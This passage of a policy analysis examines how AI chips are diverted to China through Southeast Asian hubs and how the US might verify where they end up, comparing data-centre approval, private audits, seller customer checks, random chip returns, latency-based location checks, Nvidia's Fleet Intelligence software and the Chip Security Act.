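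| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud, Thailand | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

These loans total about $11.5 billion, which is the amount in doubt rather than the amount cancelled. The South Korean project is affected even though South Korea is not one of the five countries with the new licence requirement, because the limit on large rentals to Chinese companies applies everywhere. Zankore has no reported Chinese customer, but its lenders still want to know whether the chips can legally reach Indonesia.

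A fall in AI shares had already made some lenders nervous before the rule, and scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed may have made Nvidia more cautious. Still, bankers cited the rule for their decisions, and several paused within a day or two of its announcement. NDTV reports that S&P Global Ratings expects lenders to remain more careful even if Washington reverses the rule. The Business Times describes lenders as more cautious but not in retreat.

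Malaysia's government also acted after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms. The trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. This is striking because Malaysia says it does not enforce other states' unilateral controls. The instruction required no new law or trained inspectors, but the government could act quickly because Washington had supplied the names. Operators will find it harder to recognise a new company with the same owners.

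Nothing yet shows that less hardware is being diverted to China. If no new servers reach Malaysian-owned firms, those firms cannot divert any, but the halt also stops honest buyers. It does not remove servers already in the region. An operator that loses its Chinese tenants and still has loans to repay could be tempted to sell idle machines to a smuggler. New purchases may move to countries without the licence requirement, such as India or the Philippines. The Russian routes took two to four months to appear, so the first signs of such a shift might come between January and March 2027.

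Such a shift in AI server shipments should be easier to trace than the shift in goods bound for Russia. Thousands of companies made the sanctioned goods that reached Russia, and many of those goods were cheap and common. Only a few companies build most AI servers, each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its serial number links it to a sale. If a new firm in Manila ordered hundreds of them, Nvidia or the server builder could notice before shipping, whereas customs officers in Kyrgyzstan had no such help with parts like capacitors.

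### Threats, rewards and assistance

Threats worked fastest on companies. Banks began refusing Russian payments within weeks, and Nvidia stopped shipments within days of the new rule. The banks and Nvidia had staff who could act immediately, and they had much more to lose in the United States than in the trade they gave up. Governments usually took longer, unless they already had the necessary powers. A small reseller with no American business may not respond to such a threat, although it may lose its supplier or its bank.

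The Russian case also suggests that a threat is less effective if Washington rarely carries it out and traders have time to find other routes. But if Washington carries it out so often that Malaysian firms cannot get licences however carefully they check their customers, those firms have less reason to check and more reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

The evidence on rewards comes mainly from the UAE, which gained American nuclear cooperation after passing its 2007 law and easier access to AI chips in 2026. Each time it also gave Washington other things, including a promise not to enrich uranium in the first case and military support in the second. Better export controls may have been necessary, but they were probably not enough on their own. Malaysia's experience since 2025 is less encouraging for governments considering reform. It introduced a permit and seized servers,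 but the US then imposed the same licence requirement on it as on Thailand, which had done less. Malaysia might have been treated more harshly without the permit, but other hubs have no way of knowing that.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of assistance. The banks needed no foreign training because they already knew how to check customers. Customs services in the hubs often lack that knowledge, so assistance probably matters most once a threat or a reward has persuaded their governments to act.

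The UAE between 2007 and 2010 is the nearest example of a hub under all three influences: it faced a possible American restriction, wanted a nuclear agreement and had received export control training. It passed a law within months of the American proposal and was closing companies three years later. One case isn't enough to tell which influence mattered most, especially since UN sanctions on Iran were tightening at the same time. BIS could run a clearer test in Southeast Asia by publishing what it expects from inspections, helping hubs meet that standard and then approving licences faster for those that do. Other governments could then see whether better enforcement by itself brings a reward.

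## What certification, private audits and location checks can replace

The United States could also rely less on the hubs' inspectors. It could approve data centres before they buy AI chips, send private auditors to visit them, make sellers check customers more closely, or use software to estimate where each chip is. These measures would all move work from customs officers in the hubs to companies or American officials, but none covers a chip's whole journey.

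| Method | Who checks | Who pays | What the hub must allow | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a data centre in advance | BIS and other US agencies | The operator for its security and reports, the US for reviews | Visits by US officials, and sometimes formal assurances | Before the sale and while the operator keeps the chips |
| Trusted-trader scheme | A customs service | The trader for its security, the customs service for reviews | The hub usually runs the scheme itself | During transport |
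| Certified free trade zone | An outside assessor | Mainly the zone's operator | Customs access to the zone and its records | During storage and transshipment |
| Private audit | An auditor accredited by BIS | The exporter or data centre, unless BIS sets up a fund | Foreign auditors working there and sending reports abroad | Mostly after delivery |
| Seller's customer check | The seller | The seller | Access to company records | Before the sale |
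| Random return of a chip | US officials | The chip's owner and the US | Delivery of chips to a US embassy or office | After delivery |
| Location check | The chipmaker | The chipmaker, perhaps through higher prices | Location data leaving the country | Once the chip is installed and online |

### Approving a data centre in advance

In October 2024 BIS created Data Center Validated End User status, which let approved foreign data centres receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) required applicants to list their current and potential customers, explain who could enter the building or log in to the machines, disclose any dealings with blacklisted companies, and accept on-site reviews by American officials. An applicant's own government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be used safely and securely, so the scheme still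 depended on the hub's government, even if it required fewer local inspectors.

Approved operators had to report to BIS every six months on the chips they held, when each delivery had arrived and who had received it, how they were using the computing power, and who their customers were. They could not pass chips to another company in the same country, and could move them only between their own approved sites.

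The inventory was the most useful part for detecting diversion, because BIS could compare it with sales records to see whether any delivered chips were unaccounted for. If suppliers had delivered 10,000 chips and the operator listed 9,200, with another 100 away for repair, BIS could ask about the missing 700. An operator could lie about its inventory, but a visitor with a list of serial numbers could check it.

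Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could not use the data centre scheme as BIS first wrote it, because it was open only to countries where AI chips already needed a licence. BIS expected about ten applications. In November 2026 it imposed a licence requirement on the three countries, but the same rule abolished the scheme, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The older, general validated end-user programme survives but covers only China and India.

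Some of the scheme's reporting continues in other forms. The monthly reports on exempt shipments list deliveries but not what each data centre still holds, so BIS cannot compare the two from these reports alone. It could get the missing information by making inventories and visits a condition of individual licences.

The UAE's list of approved recipients is the closest thing to the old scheme that still exists. Emirati companies can apply to join, and BIS considers their ability to comply and their record so far, according to Mondaq. The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. G42 and Core42 have temporary approval until 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. If they don't become American companies before then, they will have to apply like anyone else. BIS's decision may show how much approval depends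 on compliance rather than diplomacy.

### Trusted traders and free trade zones

Many customs services run trusted-trader schemes, which give companies that meet their security standards faster clearance and fewer inspections. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* lists the American scheme, CTPAT, and India's equivalent among the company's compliance offerings.

Trusted-trader schemes can help a hub use its inspectors better. Suppose an airport handles 100,000 consignments a year and can open 1,000 of them, or 1%. If trusted traders send 60,000 and officers open only 100 of those, the officers can open 900 of the other 40,000, or 2.25%. They would find more than twice as many smuggled servers if every smuggler were outside the scheme. But a smuggler who used a trusted freight forwarder would face only about a 0.17% chance of inspection.

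GAO found that about 4% of the American programme's members had security incidents in fiscal 2020 to 2024. This figure doesn't show whether certification works. It includes only discovered incidents, and customs has fewer chances to discover them when it inspects members less. An evaluator would also need the rate for similar companies outside the programme. Even if that rate were higher, the reason could be that careful firms are more likely to join.

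The programme also focuses on protecting members' cargo from outsiders, such as criminals who hide drugs in a container, more than on stopping members from diverting it. A front company that plans to send its own servers to China could still have good locks, vetted drivers and tidy records.

Free trade zones can also seek certification. In 2019 the OECD adopted a code of conduct for "clean" free trade zones, and it has since developed a certification scheme based on it. Under the code, zones should let customs officers carry out checks, and businesses inside them should keep digital records of goods entering and leaving. This would help at places like the Kuala Lumpur airport zone, where officers twice found AI servers under false descriptions. Good records could reveal that a firm had received 30 heavy machines and sent out 30 boxes of "components" of the same weight, but customs officers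 would still have to read the records and open the boxes.

### Paying private auditors

BIS has too few officials abroad to visit every data centre regularly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that private auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the work, though no such accreditation exists yet. The paper draws on a fuller proposal that Grunewald and Onni Aarne published in March 2026 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

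Before a visit, the data centre would send the auditor its export licence, its list of serial numbers and a map of its server racks. The auditor would check a random sample of machines against the list and file a report with BIS. The auditor could do some inspections over live video, telling staff which rack to open next. Video inspections would cost less than visits but be easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing video.

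Serial numbers on labels are not enough. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers that did not work but carried the makers' labels. An auditor should therefore check that the machines run and verify some of the chips through attestation, in which a secret key stored in each chip is used to prove its identity. Nvidia's recent AI chips already support this.

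Auditors could also check for forbidden rentals, which counting the machines would miss. The November 2026 rule's limit for Chinese customers is about 750 H100s, or 540,000 chip-hours over 30 days of continuous use. If the data centre billed those customers for more H100 time than that in a 30-day month, it must have exceeded the limit at some point. The auditor would still have to work out which customers were acting for Chinese companies.

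BIS already relies on private checks in a few cases. Applied Materials agreed to multiple audits of its compliance programme in its settlement over illegal exports to China, according to BIS. BIS also requires independent laboratory checks on every shipment of H200s sold to China, according to the Federal Register (2026). But BIS has much more power over a Californian manufacturer, or cargo still in the United States, than over a data centre in Johor.

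The audited company usually pays the auditor. An auditor who reports missing servers may lose that client, and other clients may prefer someone less thorough. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, they found that auditors chosen and paid by factories regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

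BIS could copy these changes by choosing the auditor itself and paying from a fund financed by a small fee on chip sales. A 0.1% fee on the $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 bought in the Super Micro case would have raised $2.5 million. BIS officers could also revisit a random sample of audited sites. Suppose an auditor could earn $100,000 by overlooking missing servers but would lose $5 million of future business if caught. If BIS revisited 5% of audited sites and always found the missing servers, the auditor's expected loss would be $250,000, which is more than the gain from cheating. If it revisited only 1%, the expected loss would be $50,000, and the auditor would still profit from cheating.

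Gujarat's regulator, however, had legal authority over the factories. A Malaysian data centre could refuse to let an auditor in, and BIS could then only withhold future chips or impose penalties that might be hard to collect. Operators' confidentiality agreements with customers could also keep auditors from seeing records unless the customers consented or Malaysian law changed.

Audits also miss places that nobody has declared. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. An auditor who visits only approved data centres could miss servers in an unlisted warehouse. Auditors would need sales records from Nvidia and the server builders to know that any servers were missing.

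### What sellers can find out about a buyer

Sellers can stop some diversion before a chip leaves the factory by checking who is buying it, a practice that companies, like banks, call "know your customer." Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address and declared business and compare them with government blacklists. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters also identify the buyer's owners and directors, find out where the chips will go, and check whether the order fits the buyer's business.

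Even simple checks might have exposed Janford Realtor, which allegedly did no property business, or Hao Global, which had almost no assets. Company-1 would have been harder to catch because the defendants allegedly supplied false leases for data centre space. Super Micro could have called the landlord or asked the power company about the site. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,800 servers would need about 18 megawatts, plus power for cooling, and few buildings have that much electricity available.

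Such checks are easiest to require of large companies. Avellar and Grunewald list only a few major distributors of Nvidia chips, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe a much larger network of small resellers around the world. BIS could audit the distributors' customer checks fairly easily. It could then require them to find out who a reseller's customer is before delivering the servers, instead of taking the reseller's word for it.

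BIS could also use a database to compare those customer checks with shipment records. If a reseller had received 500 chips and nobody had filed a report on the final customer, BIS could ask why. This would catch missing reports more reliably than false ones. Commercial screening software can miss a hidden owner, particularly if firms don't have to disclose who really controls them in the hub's company register.

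The seller also has a reason not to check the buyer closely, because refusing the buyer means losing the sale. The November rule's presumption of knowledge reduces this incentive, but no check before a sale can show what a buyer who seems honest will do a year later.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS could test whether chips are still in the country by having owners send in some of them for inspection. In Avellar and Grunewald's version of this test, BIS would keep a register of serial numbers and owners and pick chips from it at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send each chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Officials there would check that the chip was genuine and return it. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

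If an operator had diverted 10% of its chips and BIS requested 20 at random, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had diverted 1%, the chance would be only 18%. Random returns are therefore a good way to detect the sale of a large part of an operator's stock, but much worse for detecting the sale of a single rack.

The paper predicts that removing chips at BIS's request would cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty ones. It cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. If BIS requested another twenty, staff would have to remove more than three times as many. The burden would therefore be small only if BIS asked each operator for very few chips. BIS could lend the owner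 a spare while it held the original, which would cost the US more but keep the server running.

Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Using embassies would spare the hub's inspectors the work, but the hub's government might object to an American embassy demanding property from local companies. BIS would do better to agree on the procedure with the government first.

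### What response time reveals about location

A chip that is running and connected to the internet can help show roughly where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time the reply took limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go to the chip and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

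200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* km away

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 km from the landmark. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so an honest operator with a slow connection may fail the test.

How fast the reply needs to be depends on the hub's distance from China. The table uses approximate straight-line distances.

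| Landmark server in | Nearest large part of China | Reply time that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, about 1,900 km | Under 19 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | Southern Yunnan, about 800 km | Under 8 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | Guangxi, about 130 km | Under 1.3 milliseconds |

A server in Johor should easily pass a response-time test from Singapore. In northern Vietnam, ordinary network delays could make it hard to prove that a chip is in Vietnam rather than China, even with a landmark server in the same city. A 10-millisecond reply to Singapore could come from Johor, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, so the test is better at ruling out China than at confirming the address on a licence.

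Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic location check for H100s and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. At the price Earthmade paid, the annual cost equals that of 9 to 45 AI servers. It excludes the cost of investigators to follow up when a chip fails the check.

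Capable attackers could defeat location checks, so passing one doesn't prove that a chip is where it should be. More landmark servers and a register of each chip's approved location would make the checks harder to defeat. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip monitoring systems should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, much as nuclear inspectors do with seals and cameras. For location checks, this means treating a strange or missing reply as a reason to inspect the site.

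The biggest gap in location checks comes before installation. A chip must be powered on to respond, so the checks do not work while servers are on a plane, in a warehouse or waiting for a data centre to get power. Much of the alleged diversion took place at this stage, including in the Super Micro case.

Sellers could limit the damage by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply and holding each delivery until the previous one had come online. Suppose a new customer orders 1,000 servers. If the seller sends 50 first and none replies within two months, the seller may have lost track of 50 servers instead of 1,000. Some honest customers would miss the deadline because their building or grid connection was delayed, so the seller could send someone to inspect the unopened boxes before cancelling the order.

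Location checks also do nothing about rentals, because the rented servers stay where they are supposed to be.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and can verify a chip's identity and location. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

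Fleet Intelligence monitored more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced the requirement. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported at least 136,000 by November 2025. The requirement should considerably increase the number of monitored chips, but it applies to cloud companies, so a front company that claimed to be buying servers for its own use might not have to install the software.

Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties customers will face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could refuse to sell more chips to a cloud company that switched the software off. That would be a serious threat to a growing business, but it would matter less to a company that already had all the chips it wanted to divert.

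Nvidia would be reporting on its own customers, so it has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its client. It may lose a sale if it finds chips missing, and nobody outside the company can currently check its counts. BIS is supposed to be able to use the software in its own inspections, which helps. BIS could go further by receiving the raw replies or having an independent organisation run some of the landmark servers.

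### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

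On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last lawmaker's approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, Congress still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

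The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that chips had gone to forbidden users, and the department would study further safeguards. The act calls for techniques that are feasible when it becomes law and does not prescribe response-time checks, so the department would have a lot of influence over what companies must do.

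Supporters argue that China is evading the controls and that the US cannot enforce them without knowing where the chips are. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, cited the Super Micro charges and a second case involving Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Gigabyte rack is perhaps a better example, because a required sign-in might have shown that it was not in Malaysia months before someone found it in Shanghai.

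Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a good argument against a switch that disables a chip remotely, but a weaker one against a location check, which only needs the chip to sign a message. Any software that communicates with outside servers still gives attackers a target, so independent experts should be able to examine it. Nvidia has made this easier by publishing Fleet Intelligence as open-source software.

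Buyers may also distrust a chip that reports its location to an American company. A Malaysian bank or ministry might accept this to get Nvidia's chips but worry about what Washington would ask for next. The study of further safeguards could add to that concern if it leads to remote switches. Foreign customers would more readily accept a law that limited the data to a chip's identity and approximate location and restricted who could see them.

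The effect on sales is hard to predict. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the act could bring new compliance costs for Nvidia. Some customers might choose chips from other countries, although Chinese alternatives are weaker. But tracking could help sales if it made BIS more willing to approve licences. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved. He also worried that the new licence rules would end up "vilifying an entire region".

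An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps not technically feasible. Nvidia's decision to require its own software makes that objection much less convincing for chips in working data centres, but it remains reasonable for chips in transit. A location check can only detect diversion after it has happened, so the Commerce Department should not assume that it can prevent diversion.

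### What still needs the hub

Only the hub's officers can lawfully stop a suspicious shipment at its airport. If a seller learns that a customer's 50 servers have never come online, it can cancel the next order and notify BIS, but it can't search a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur, whereas Malaysian customs can open the boxes and hold them. A more precise alert would make this much easier, because officers could look for particular serial numbers instead of checking every shipment of computer parts.

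Investigators also need the hub's legal powers after a diversion. A private auditor can ask to see bank records, but the police can get a court to order a bank to produce them. Singapore's police seized assets in the Aperia cases, which neither Nvidia nor an accredited auditor could have done. A reseller's owner will go to prison only if a court in the hub convicts them or the hub extradites them.

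The hub government's consent matters even for methods that don't use its officers. American officials need permission to visit data centres, and private auditors must be able to send their findings abroad. A government that objected to continuous tracking could forbid local companies to share the data. Washington could respond by denying those companies chips, but that would also punish honest buyers.

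Sharing the results with the hub would give its government more reason to agree. Washington could give Malaysia the importers' names it has asked for and also tell it which firms' chips had failed to come online. BIS and Nvidia would have to be careful about whom they told, since a corrupt official could warn the smuggler. They could start with a small, vetted team at Malaysian customs and an agreement on how quickly its officers would visit the site.
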